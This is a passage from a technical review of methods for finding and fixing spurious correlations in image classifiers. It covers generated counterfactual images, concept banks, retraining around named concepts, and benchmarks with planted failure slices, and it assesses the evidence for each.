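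A larger check looked for 36 other mistakes, using five classifiers and up to 100 Google pictures per search. Only six of the mistakes occurred in the real pictures at all. The clearest was mistaking robins for hummingbirds, which rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the search was for flying robins. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few pictures to reveal the other mistakes, but that can't explain all of them. The original classifier mistook 41.7% of the generated white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs, while none of the five classifiers made that mistake with a real one. The 41.7% probably comes from only about a dozen images, but even a true rate of 10% would almost certainly have produced at least one case among 100 suitable photographs. Imagen may draw feather boas that look more like dogs than real boas do.

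### The plate in the grass

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Dataset Interfaces* of a generated test that points to the wrong cause. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates, so grass appeared to make the classifier fail almost completely.

But the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and Stable Diffusion draws nearly all its plates empty, with or without grass. When Vendrow and colleagues generated plates that looked like those in ImageNet, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. Accuracy on empty plates without grass was 6%, so the missing food lowered accuracy much more than the grass did. As a further check, they photographed real plates on a table and in the grass, with and without food. An engineer could probably have caught the mistake earlier by also testing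 Stable Diffusion's plates without grass, since those were empty too.

To match the dataset, the researchers use textual inversion. They keep the image generator fixed and search for a vector that works like a new word for the class, so that prompts containing it produce images that look like the class's training images. They can then ask for this particular kind of plate "in the grass", and they use CLIP to discard images that don't fit the class or the context well enough. In a test with crowd workers, the generated images contained the right object and context more often than images from Bing search. Images retrieved from the LAION web collection showed the context about as often, but more of them lacked the object.

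### Editing the caption and then the picture

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits existing photographs, which comes closer to a paired test. A captioner describes the photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption (the subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the style). The software rejects changes that are too close in meaning to the class label or to the original words. Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to match the new caption, reusing much of its internal record of the original so that the rest changes as little as possible. CLIP checks whether the picture has changed in the same way as the caption.

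The researchers tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes for which models are known to rely on context. As controls, they used Stable Diffusion to rebuild each photograph without edits, and they also made edits that changed a random word in the caption.

| Classifier | Original | Rebuilt, no edit | Random word changed | Deliberate edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
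| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Rebuilding the photographs barely changed accuracy, so redrawing them doesn't by itself make them harder to classify. The random edits are a stricter control, although a random word may also name something that affects accuracy. The deliberate edits lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.8 points more than the random edits did. But when a prediction counted as correct if the label was among the top five guesses, the deliberate edits no longer consistently lowered accuracy more than the random ones.

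Wrong labels could account for much of the remaining drop. Fifteen people looked at 50 edited pictures and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If a classifier got 80% of the other 5% right before the edit and none afterwards, its accuracy would fall by 4 points. That is most of the drop for ResNet-50 and almost all of it for ConvNeXt. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and people might also reject some of the labels on the unedited photographs.

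The more useful results concern single classes. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed when an edit replaced the huskies with schnauzers. Its predictions for howler monkeys depended strongly on background colour. To find such cases, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits and ranked the groups by the average absolute change in the probability of the correct label. This score treats increases and decreases alike, so even an irrelevant edit gets a positive score. If an edit raises the probability by 0.1 in half the pictures and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the score is 0.1 although the average effect is zero.

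### Mistakes that need several attributes

An attribute may cause errors only in combination with others. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) searches for such combinations with a method called PromptAttack. For images of minivans, they varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible prompts. Generating 16 images for each prompt would have required about 300,000 images. They instead chose 1,230 prompts so that every combination of values for any three of the attributes appeared at least once, which required fewer than 20,000.

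PromptAttack ranks the prompts by the median probability that the classifier gives to a particular wrong label, so a few badly drawn pictures have little effect on the ranking. For one of the prompts it found, "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", a ViT-B/16 classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 new pictures as snowplows. When the researchers changed one attribute at a time from an ordinary picture, the classifier still recognised the minivan. They suggest that snowy forests and orange paint are more typical of snowplows, and that a rear view hides the fact that there is no plough.

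An engineer who added snow to 200 ordinary minivans might therefore find no effect and wrongly rule out snow. It also helps to remove the attribute from pictures in the error slice. The irrelevant edits are essential for this test because all the original predictions are wrong, so an edit can raise accuracy but can't lower it. Removing snow would appear to help even if it only disturbed the classifier at random.

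The combination also caused errors on real photographs. Metzen and colleagues selected 16 pictures from LAION that matched the prompt, and the classifiers labelled between 6 and 8 of them as snowplows. One classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made this mistake on only 1% of the generated pictures but on 6 of the 16 real ones, so the generated pictures may have understated the problem. But there was no comparison set of ordinary minivan photographs, and the CLIP search may have been biased toward minivans that look like snowplows.

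Listing the attributes in advance also helps reach rare combinations. When Metzen and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for 40,000 pictures of "a car", the rarest of 100 combinations of colour, background and type made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. With explicit prompts, every combination made up at least 0.5%. Wiles and colleagues start with a plain prompt, so their method can miss rare failures. They found that their classifier was more likely to mistake a Persian cat for a snow leopard when the cat was against a green background. The mistake was five times as common for cats in snow, but the plain prompt rarely produces such pictures.

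### An agent that revises its hypothesis

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, have a language model plan the experiments. Their system, SAIA, looks for attributes that raise or lower a vision model's score for an object. It works in rounds:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks at the real pictures that get the highest scores and lists attributes that might explain them.
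2. It writes code to generate pictures or edit existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and records the scores. It continues until it settles on an explanation.
3. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the explanation is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. All of them include the object.
4. An image generator draws the pictures, and the software compares the predicted scores with the actual ones. If the averages of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops.
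5. Otherwise, the language model examines the pictures that didn't fit, revises its explanation and starts another round of experiments.

In one run, SAIA concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. The new pictures suggested that the high scores came from children playing with the bear, so SAIA tested that instead. SAIA stops after at most ten rounds, but most runs took two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

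Everything except the named attribute can vary within each group in step 4, so the 20 pictures are not pairs. If the generator adds children to most of its classrooms, "classroom" may pass this test even though the children cause the scores. The edits in step 2 can separate the two effects if the agent tries this.

Li and colleagues applied SAIA to CLIP and to YOLOv8, an object detector for driving scenes. They then checked the findings on real pictures selected for having or lacking the attribute. The table gives the average scores with and without it.

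| Model and object | Named attribute | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | Seen from behind or at an angle | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

For CLIP, the differences were smaller in real pictures. In a third test, on wine glasses, the difference fell from 0.06 to 0.01. People also recognise a stranger as a teacher partly by the classroom, so a lower score without one may be reasonable.

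The result for pedestrians is more worrying, because a person away from a crossing is still a pedestrian and a score of 0.07 would probably count as a missed detection. But the real pictures weren't matched on other features, so people away from crossings may also be farther from the camera or partly hidden. These scores alone also don't give the detector's error rate.

Li and colleagues measured how much the revisions helped by using models they had built to depend on known attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of five cases where a model needed the two together, and in one of five where either was enough. A similar agent without the revision step did not find both in any of these cases. In a broader comparison, a language model judged which of two explanations was closer to the truth. For the models with the strongest dependence, it chose SAIA's explanation about 60% of the time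 against each of three alternatives, where 50% would mean no difference.

SAIA's explanations also predicted the models' scores better with each round. This is weaker evidence, because SAIA uses nearly the same measure to decide whether to run another round. The revisions seem to help most with combinations of attributes, but that finding is based on very few models.

### What else can change the prediction

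An edit can change more than the intended attribute. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person more muscular and altered their apparent sex. When LANCE changed "people" to "athletes", the generator altered their apparent race. A reviewer can often spot such changes by comparing the two images. Recolouring a leaf won't reveal them, because that edit shouldn't affect the person. The engineer needs another edit that changes only the suspected side effect, such as one that changes the person's sex without adding a lifeguard's uniform.

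The label may also stop being correct. LANCE turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar", and Imagen once drew a lemon without the saltshaker that was supposed to be with it. Wiles and colleagues estimate that Imagen draws the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts, which is three times the classifier's total error rate on ordinary generated images of flies. Imagen may draw a bee when the prompt asks for a fly on a flower, and the classifier would then be right to call it a bee.

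People can catch most of these cases if they judge the label without seeing the prediction. In the example with 200 pairs, they should review all 40 pairs in which the prediction changed. If they reviewed only the 30 that turned from right to wrong, every discarded pair would lower the measured effect, while bad pairs among the other 10 would remain.

Generated pictures can be harder or easier to classify than real ones. Stable Diffusion's empty plates were much harder than those in ImageNet, but Imagen's pictures were much easier. ResNet-50 made errors on 0.48% of Imagen's flies and 0.93% of its crayfish, compared with 8% and 18% in ImageNet's test set. Comparing two groups of generated pictures removes errors that the generator adds equally to both. The measured effect may still differ from the effect in real photographs, because few predictions will change if nearly all the generated pictures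 are very easy.

The most difficult case is a generator that has learned the same association as the classifier. It may draw a more bee-like fly when the prompt mentions a flower, just as CLIP may retrieve bee-like ants in a search for flowers. A reviewer may miss this because the picture still shows a fly. A second generator helps little if it was trained on similar pictures.

A biased image generator can also hide an effect by rarely producing images of the group needed for comparison. Li and colleagues tested SAIA with a deliberately biased generator on a tie detector they had made to favor ties worn by men. SAIA still found the attribute every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly images of men.

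The three main checks therefore cover different problems:

| Problem | Human review | Irrelevant edits | Matched real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit changes something else | Catches visible changes | Measure damage common to all edits | Avoid it if everything else stays the same |
| The label no longer holds | Catches most cases | Help only if they spoil labels equally often | Avoid it, because the photographer knows what the object is |
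| Generated images are harder or easier | Helps little | Remove errors added by editing | Measure the effect on real images |
| The generator shares the bias | May miss subtle changes | Help little | Avoid it, because no generator is involved |

Matched photographs take more work, but a few pairs may be enough to detect a large effect. If adding the attribute turns six correct predictions wrong and no wrong predictions right, the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.03, however many other pairs show no change. For the detector that seemed to miss stop signs in snow, an engineer could photograph the same 20 signs from the same spots, with and without snow, in similar light.

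## Picking a spurious concept and retraining around it

Editing an image tests an attribute directly, but the image generator can change other things too. An engineer can instead make the change inside the classifier, which turns each image into a vector before it predicts a label. The engineer shifts that vector in the direction that represents "snow" and checks whether the label changes. This requires a concept bank, a fixed list of human-readable concepts, each with a direction in the classifier's representation space. The engineer can also use the bank to help choose which concepts to retrain around.

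### Building a concept bank

The directions usually come from examples. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) collected 100 images with and 100 images without each concept, such as snow, stripes or blur. They ran the images through the network up to its last hidden layer and trained a linear support vector machine to separate the two sets of vectors. The concept's direction is perpendicular to the boundary, and an image's distance from the boundary measures how strongly the concept is present. Of 170 concepts, they kept the 168 whose boundary classified at least 70% of held-out examples correctly, which is a low threshold because guessing would get about half right.

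A direction reflects every difference between the two sets of examples, including unintended ones. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) noticed that the "tree" pictures in BRODEN, a collection of labelled visual concepts, often also show people, such as hikers. Abid and colleagues had adapted many of their concepts from BRODEN, so their "tree" direction may partly represent people. Wu and colleagues instead used Stable Diffusion to generate 200 pictures for each of 224 concepts, with the concept's name as the prompt. They found these pictures less biased than BRODEN's, but warn that the generator may have its own biases.

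For a classifier that takes CLIP vectors as input, text can replace the examples. Subtracting the vector for "a photo of a dog" from the vector for "a photo of a dog in snow" gives a direction for snow, which is how Jain and colleagues built their caption directions. Because both vectors come from text, the subtraction also cancels most of the modality gap. Building a bank of thousands of concepts takes almost no work. But the directions have no meaning in an ordinary network's representation space unless someone first learns a map between that space and CLIP's, as LADDER does.

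### The smallest change that corrects a mistake

Abid and colleagues use the bank to explain individual mistakes. Their method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), looks for a small set of concept changes that would lead the classifier to the correct label *y* for a misclassified image *x*. It solves

$$\min_{w}\;L\Big(y,\;t\big(b(x)+\sum_i w_i\tilde c_i\big)\Big)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1+\beta\lVert w\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i^{\min}\le w_i\le w_i^{\max}$$

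Here *b* is the network up to its last hidden layer, *t* is the rest, and *L* is the loss, which is low when the classifier is confident of the correct label. The vector *c̃_i* is the direction of concept *i*, scaled so that a weight *w_i* of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept seen in the examples. The α penalty pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the explanation short. A large positive weight for "stripes" means that adding stripes would help the classifier recognise a zebra, and a large negative weight means that removing them would.

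The limits on *w_i* rule out impossible changes. If the concept's boundary indicates that the image already contains snow, the method can't add more. Abid and colleagues show why this matters with a classifier trained on dogs in water and dogs on beds. A simpler version of the method, which tries one concept at a time, attributed a mistake to missing water even though the picture contained water.

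To test CCE, they trained 20 classifiers to recognize five kinds of animal, planting one correlation in each classifier's training data. For one classifier, every training picture of a dog also showed snow. They ran CCE on 50 misclassified pictures that lacked the planted concept and checked whether CCE ranked that concept in its top three. It did in 95% of cases on average, compared with 91% for the simpler version, 73% for the earlier method CoCoX, and 4% when they ran CCE on a classifier trained without the planted correlations. CCE detected the concept less reliably when the correlation was weaker, but it still found the concept in most of the scenarios when only about 20% of the training images contained it.

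The test was easier than it looks. Abid and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, so *t* was linear up to the final conversion to probabilities. If *W* is that layer's weight matrix, adding a concept changes the class scores by

$$W(b(x)+\tilde c_i)-W\,b(x)=W\tilde c_i$$

which doesn't depend on the image. If missing snow explains one mistake, it will tend to explain the others too, so the 50 images are far from 50 independent tests. The planted correlation also sits in the same layer in which the bank measures concepts. A correlation learned deeper in the network might be harder to find.

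Finding the planted concept also doesn't show that it caused each mistake. In one scenario, the classifier recognised 82% of elephants pictured with buildings and 72% of those without. CCE listed "building" for all 50 mistakes on elephants without buildings. If adding a building lowered the error rate from 28% to 18%, almost two-thirds of those mistakes would remain. This is a rough estimate because each accuracy comes from only 50 images. CCE also listed "water" for 66% of the birds misclassified by a control classifier in which the concept hadn't been planted, compared with 96% when it had.

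The concept bank also has to contain the spurious concept. After Abid and colleagues removed "bed" from the bank, the top concepts for a model trained on photos of dogs on beds included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard", which an engineer could probably interpret. When they removed "snow", the top concepts were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". An engineer who trusted that list might collect the wrong images, such as photos of dogs near traffic.

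When a skin-condition classifier misdiagnosed dark-skinned patients with allergic contact dermatitis, CCE identified dark skin as a problem in 23 of 24 mistakes. This explanation is plausible because the training set had 259 images of the condition on the lightest skin and only 24 on the darkest. But the classifier was only 20% accurate across its 114 skin conditions, so it might have made many of these mistakes on light skin too. CCE also sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan" for skin images, which Abid and colleagues attribute to similar textures.

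### Concepts that matter in some groups but not others

CCE explains mistakes but leaves the classifier unchanged. DISC, a method by Wu and colleagues, finds possibly spurious concepts during training and acts on them. It assumes that a spurious concept helps the classifier in only some parts of the data. For example, a bed helps identify cats in indoor pictures but not in outdoor ones, while a cat's shape helps in both.

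The software first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its representations and predictions to split each class into two or three clusters. It combines one cluster from each class into a group *G_j*, so that every group contains all the labels. For each group, it computes how the loss ℓ changes with the weights ω of the last layer and compares that gradient with the direction *v_i* of each concept:

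$$M_j=\nabla_\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in G_j}\,\ell(f(x),y),\qquad S_i=\operatorname{Var}_j\big[(v_i\cdot M_j^{\top})_{y_i'}\big]$$

The product *v_i* · *M_j*ᵀ has one number per class, which indicates how strongly group *j* ties the concept to that class. DISC takes the class *y′_i* with the largest total and measures how much that class's number varies between groups. Suppose the class is "cat" and there are three groups, with numbers of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for "bed" and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45 for "whiskers". The variance is 0.127 for "bed" and 0.002 for "whiskers", so DISC treats "bed" as the spurious concept.

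The next step is to balance the classes. The software draws pictures of beds from the bank and blends them with the training pictures of dogs:

$$x'=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{bed}}$$

The blended image keeps the label "dog" and resembles a double exposure, because the random weight λ averages one half. DISC picks concepts with higher variance more often. After each pass through the data, it recomputes the variances for the updated classifier and chooses again, because suppressing one cue can make the classifier rely on another.

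A concept can vary between groups without being spurious. A cat's ears are part of what makes it a cat, but they may help identify it in close-ups and be hidden when it is curled up asleep. A spurious concept can also stay the same across groups. If every training picture of a cat shows a bed, DISC can't tell the cat from the bed, and Wu and colleagues assume this doesn't happen.

The DISC experiments use four datasets. MetaShift's training images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while its test images show both animals with shelves. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, and its test sets reverse the correlations in the training data. The table compares DISC with JTT, which gives extra weight to images that a first classifier got wrong, and with the group-robust training of Sagawa and colleagues. The figures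 are worst-group accuracies, except for ISIC, where they are average AUROCs.

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Group-robust training | DISC with random concepts | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 86.7% | 90.6% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 33.4% | 30.8% | 32.1% | 36.1% |
| ISIC | 36.4% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 49.3% | 55.1% |

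The clearest evidence for DISC comes from MetaShift, where its score is slightly higher in the paper's main results, at 73.5%. On FMoW, standard training with ordinary data augmentation reached 35.7%, so DISC's advantage is within the noise. On ISIC the improvement is large, but an AUROC of 55.1% is still close to chance. For Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the minority group. This weighting requires knowing the groups in advance, and it raised worst-group accuracy to 76.2% even without DISC.

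### Intervening on a layer of concepts

CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, does not need estimated directions because it works only on concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts before the label. Changing "medium size" from present to absent requires only overwriting one number.

CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that most influence the label on misclassified images. If *ĉ_i* is the predicted probability of concept *i* and *ŷ* is the predicted distribution over labels, the score is

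$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y)$$

where *D*_KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The software averages the score over the errors in each class and keeps the top concepts. It then clusters the misclassified images by their predictions for these concepts, with extra terms in the loss that favour clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts. To name a cluster, it overwrites each concept again and selects those that most change whether an image belongs to the cluster.

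Neither step tests whether fixing the concept would fix the mistake. The first score counts any change in the label, whether or not it is towards the right answer. It also gives little weight to correcting a concept that the model is confidently wrong about. Suppose the model gives a landbird an 80% probability of being a waterbird. That would fall to 30% if "medium size" were absent and rise to 85% if it were present. With a predicted probability of 0.9 for "medium size", the score is 0.066. At 0.99, with everything else the same, the score would be 0.014, although correcting the concept would help just as much. The naming step concerns cluster membership, not the label. An engineer can run the missing test in seconds by setting a suspected concept to its true value and counting how many errors disappear.

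Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on the same concept-based classifiers. With the two stages trained together, CB-SLICE's precision@10 was 0.83 on Waterbirds, 0.91 on MetaShift and 1.00 on pairs of digits that the classifier had to add up, compared with 0.62, 0.86 and 0.41 for Domino. Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE does well because it clusters only misclassified images, a step that doesn't depend on the concept layer. The list of concepts also included the planted attributes, such as the background of the bird or the colour red, so the right name was always available.

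The concept layer makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of failure. In some slices, the classifier gets a concept wrong. For example, it misread the digit 3 as a 2 and gave a total of 5 instead of 6, which calls for more varied pictures of the digit 3. In other slices, it gets all the listed concepts right but still chooses the wrong label, usually because the combination is rare. In the digit data, 90% of the pairs of ones were red, and the classifier recognised both digits in the other pairs but added them up wrongly. This kind of failure calls for more pairs of ones that aren't red.

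Building a concept bottleneck model requires concept labels. The Waterbirds labels covered 112 bird attributes. Software can generate such labels, as it did for MetaShift, but noisy or missing labels make the method less reliable. Konforti and colleagues leave retraining to future work.

### Suppressing a concept without retraining

Some engineers can't retrain a classifier because they received it already trained. For this case, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, extract concepts from the classifier instead of choosing them in advance. They cut images into patches and factorise the patches' activations into a few directions, 10 per class for Waterbirds and CelebA. Each patch's activations are approximately a weighted sum of these directions, with no negative weights. The directions have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents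 by looking at the patches that activate it most.

To rank the directions, the method nudges the representation of a misclassified image towards the correct label and checks which directions appear or disappear. For the class "waterbird", a direction is suspicious if the nudge adds it to waterbirds that the classifier missed and removes it from landbirds misclassified as waterbirds. Vitry and colleagues reason that a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird, so the missing direction is more likely to represent the water than the bird.

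Suppressing the top-ranked directions at inference time raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA. The directions clearly corresponded to the background on Waterbirds but had little to do with sex on CelebA. Among the statistically significant pairs, the average correlation with the annotated attribute was 0.16 for the suspicious directions and 0.12 for the rest. It would therefore be mostly wrong to label the suppressed directions "woman" because accuracy on blond men improved.

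### From a name to a retrained classifier

B2T, Clarify and similar methods produce names without a corresponding direction in the classifier, but these names can guide retraining if software can find the training images they describe. Kim and colleagues put each keyword with a score above 1.0 into a prompt such as "a photo of a bird in the forest", then used CLIP to assign every image to the closest prompt. These assignments matched the true groups better than those of Domino, JTT or Jain and colleagues' method, and were close to perfect for blond men and for waterbirds on land.

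The groups then go into the training objective. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\;\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Kim and colleagues report that classifiers trained this way with B2T's groups outperformed earlier debiasing methods. Retraining only the network's last layer, on data in which the groups are balanced, takes less compute. This works if the network already represents both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight.

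Small errors in the assignment matter a great deal when one group is rare. Within a class, let *q*₁ be the share of bias-conflicting images in the named group and *q*₀ their share in the rest of the class. If training gives both parts equal weight, the bias-conflicting images receive

$$\frac{q_1+q_0}{2}$$

of the weight of the class. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. With perfect assignment, the share for those on land rises from 5% to 50%. If CLIP puts 10% of each kind in the wrong group, the "land" group contains about 50 birds on land and 106 on water. The share is then only 16%, even though the name is right and CLIP is right about 90% of the images.

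In the Clarify study, Lee and colleagues had 26 non-experts describe a classifier's failures, and retraining with these descriptions improved worst-group accuracy. For 31 ImageNet groups that the researchers themselves had described, retraining raised accuracy from 21.1% to 28.7%. This gain is modest given that the groups had very large error gaps, so describing a failure well doesn't guarantee that retraining will fix it. The training data may contain too few images of these groups, or some of the images may be hard or ambiguous however heavily they are weighted.

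*GH-ESD* applies the same idea to object detection. After the method identified "bicycle partially occluded by a person" as a failure, the researchers gave matching training images more weight. Mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on all the bicycle images. But they measured the gain on bicycles in general and didn't try giving extra weight to other difficult bicycles, so the result doesn't show how much the name contributed.

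### Does a gain show that the name was right?

If a repair worked only when the name was right, better names should produce better classifiers. *GH-ESD* also compares four methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, with ten training runs each. This table combines that comparison with the precision@10 of the methods' slices.

| Method | Waterbirds: precision@10 | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy | CelebA: precision@10 | CelebA: worst-group accuracy |
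|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.896 | 0.85 | 0.878 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.898 | 0.90 | 0.827 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.889 | 0.90 | 0.600 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 0.904 | 1.00 | 0.882 |

On Waterbirds, the four classifiers were practically tied, with the highest and lowest scores differing by 1.5 points, about one and a half standard errors if the published spreads are standard deviations. LADDER's slices were the least precise, but its repaired classifier did as well as the others. On CelebA, Domino and FACTS had equally precise slices, but their classifiers' scores differed by 23 points.

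The repairs also differed. For LADDER, the researchers trained one classifier per slice and combined their predictions, and combining predictions can raise accuracy by itself. For the other three, they scored every image by its similarity to the discovered slices and retrained the last layer on high- and low-scoring images. This second repair depends on how the method ranks the whole dataset, while precision@10 covers only the top ten images, which may explain the result for FACTS. Because the repair used these image scores, the phrase attached to a Domino slice probably played no part in it.

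Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by running DISC with randomly chosen concepts. On Waterbirds, random concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 85.9%, which is 89% of the gain from the concepts DISC chose. Giving the minority group extra weight reached 76.2%, and random concepts achieved more than three-quarters of the gain beyond that. They weren't completely arbitrary, since about a third of the concept bank for this dataset consisted of nature concepts such as "forest" and "lake". On MetaShift, where the bank was broader, random concepts achieved only about 23% of the gain. Choosing the right concept therefore matters on some datasets but hardly at all on Waterbirds, the one researchers use most often.

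DISC works almost as well with related concepts as with the right ones. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the concept bank, DISC chose "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Without "sofa" and "bed", it chose "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley" for cats, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, though few people would connect "paisley", a fabric pattern, with a bed.

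A classifier can improve even if nobody names the spurious concept. JTT only increases the weight of misclassified images, and it reached 86.7% on Waterbirds. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, using lipstick and other stand-ins for sex gave 84% of the improvement that came from using sex itself. All these repairs shift weight towards the same rare images, and the classifier improves regardless of the name an engineer gives them.

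### What a wrong name does to the classifier

Suppose an engineer describes the failing waterbirds as "facing left", but direction has nothing to do with the errors. About 5% of the waterbirds facing each way stand on land, so the formula for balanced groups still gives waterbirds on land a 5% share, and retraining does not help them. If only 50 waterbirds face left, balancing also gives each one as much weight as 21 of the others, and the classifier may memorise them.

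A name that is too narrow can reduce the weight of some of the affected images. Suppose half of the 56 waterbirds on land stand against bamboo, and the engineer balances the class by "bamboo". Those 28 birds then receive half of the class's weight, while the share of the other 28, which stand against broadleaf forest, drops from 2.5% to 1.3%. The birds against broadleaf forest benefit only if the classifier learns from the bamboo images to ignore backgrounds in general.

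Retraining can lower average accuracy even when the spurious concept is named correctly. On Waterbirds, DISC lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.8%. With random concepts it fell to 91.0%, almost twice the drop, and worst-group accuracy improved slightly less.

The most harmful mistake is to treat part of the label's meaning as spurious. For the skin lesion images, the concepts with the highest variance in DISC were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". Wu and colleagues reasonably match these to attributes that people had annotated in the images, such as rulers for "stripes". But dermatologists also look for irregular dots inside a lesion when assessing it for melanoma. If the classifier had been using those dots, blending dotted pictures into the other class would have taught it to ignore a real symptom of melanoma.

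A wrong name can also hide the remaining failure. On Waterbirds, researchers compute worst-group accuracy from the true groups. An engineer with a new dataset doesn't have those and can compute it only for the named groups. Accuracy on those groups may rise while the real failure remains.

The engineer can test how much the name contributed by repeating the retraining with a random group of the same size, and again with a group of misclassified images chosen without any name. If all three classifiers improve equally, the gain is not evidence that the name helped. The test images should include pictures with the attribute, pictures with the most plausible alternative attributes, and ordinary pictures of the class, so that the engineer can see whether a gain on one kind came with a loss on another.

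## Scoring methods on planted slices

A classifier can improve after retraining even when the name was wrong, so researchers also test naming methods more directly. They build a failure into a dataset or model, run the method without revealing the answer, and check whether it finds the planted slice.

### Planting a failure through the training data

Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such tests, which they call settings, for Domino. Each consists of a dataset, a classifier trained on it and a planted slice. Of the settings, 984 use ordinary photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity.

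They plant failures in three ways. For a rare slice, they cut one subclass down to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a noisy-label slice, they give between 1% and 30% of a subclass the wrong label. For a correlation slice, they choose images so that the label and another attribute have a correlation α between 0.2 and 0.8. In a dataset of *n* images, the number that need to have both is about

$$n_{11}=n\left(\mu_y\mu_c+\alpha\,\sigma_y\sigma_c\right),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

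where μ_y and μ_c are the shares of images with the label and with the attribute. For 1,000 faces, half of them blond and half of them women, a correlation of 0.6 requires 400 blond women, 100 blond men, 100 other women and 400 other men. The paper's appendix leaves out the square root. If the software does too, the correlation in this example would be only 0.15.

A trained classifier may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of these gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with simulated classifiers. For photographs, the simulated classifiers correctly label 40% of the images in the planted slice and 75% of the rest, with errors outside the slice scattered at random. The planted slice is then almost certainly the only right answer, and methods usually score higher.

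The public version of these tests, dcbench, has 886 settings. Its correlation slices come from CelebA, and its rare and noisy-label slices come from ImageNet.

Most of these settings contain one kind of failure. The NICO++ protocol of Yenamandra and colleagues is harder because a method must separate five bias-conflicting slices per class at each correlation strength.

### Shapes, built-in rules and real errors

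Nobody can list every group of photographs on which a classifier might fail. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem with SpotCheck, a test that generates random scenes of squares, circles, rectangles and text that vary in size, colour, texture and background. A classifier learns to detect squares, but the training images in the planted slices (which they call blindspots) have the wrong label. One blindspot might be all scenes with both a square and a circle. The trained classifiers were right on about 99% of the images outside the blindspots and almost none of those inside.

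Li and colleagues built the failure into the model instead. Their benchmark for SAIA, the agent that revises its own hypotheses, has 130 models with 18 kinds of dependence. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If the detector gives an image the score *O*(*x*), the combined model returns

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present}\\(1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

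The paper calls α a multiplication factor, but its statement that higher values mean stronger dependence is true only if α is the share of the score removed. With α = 0.9, a bird away from the beach then keeps a tenth of its score.

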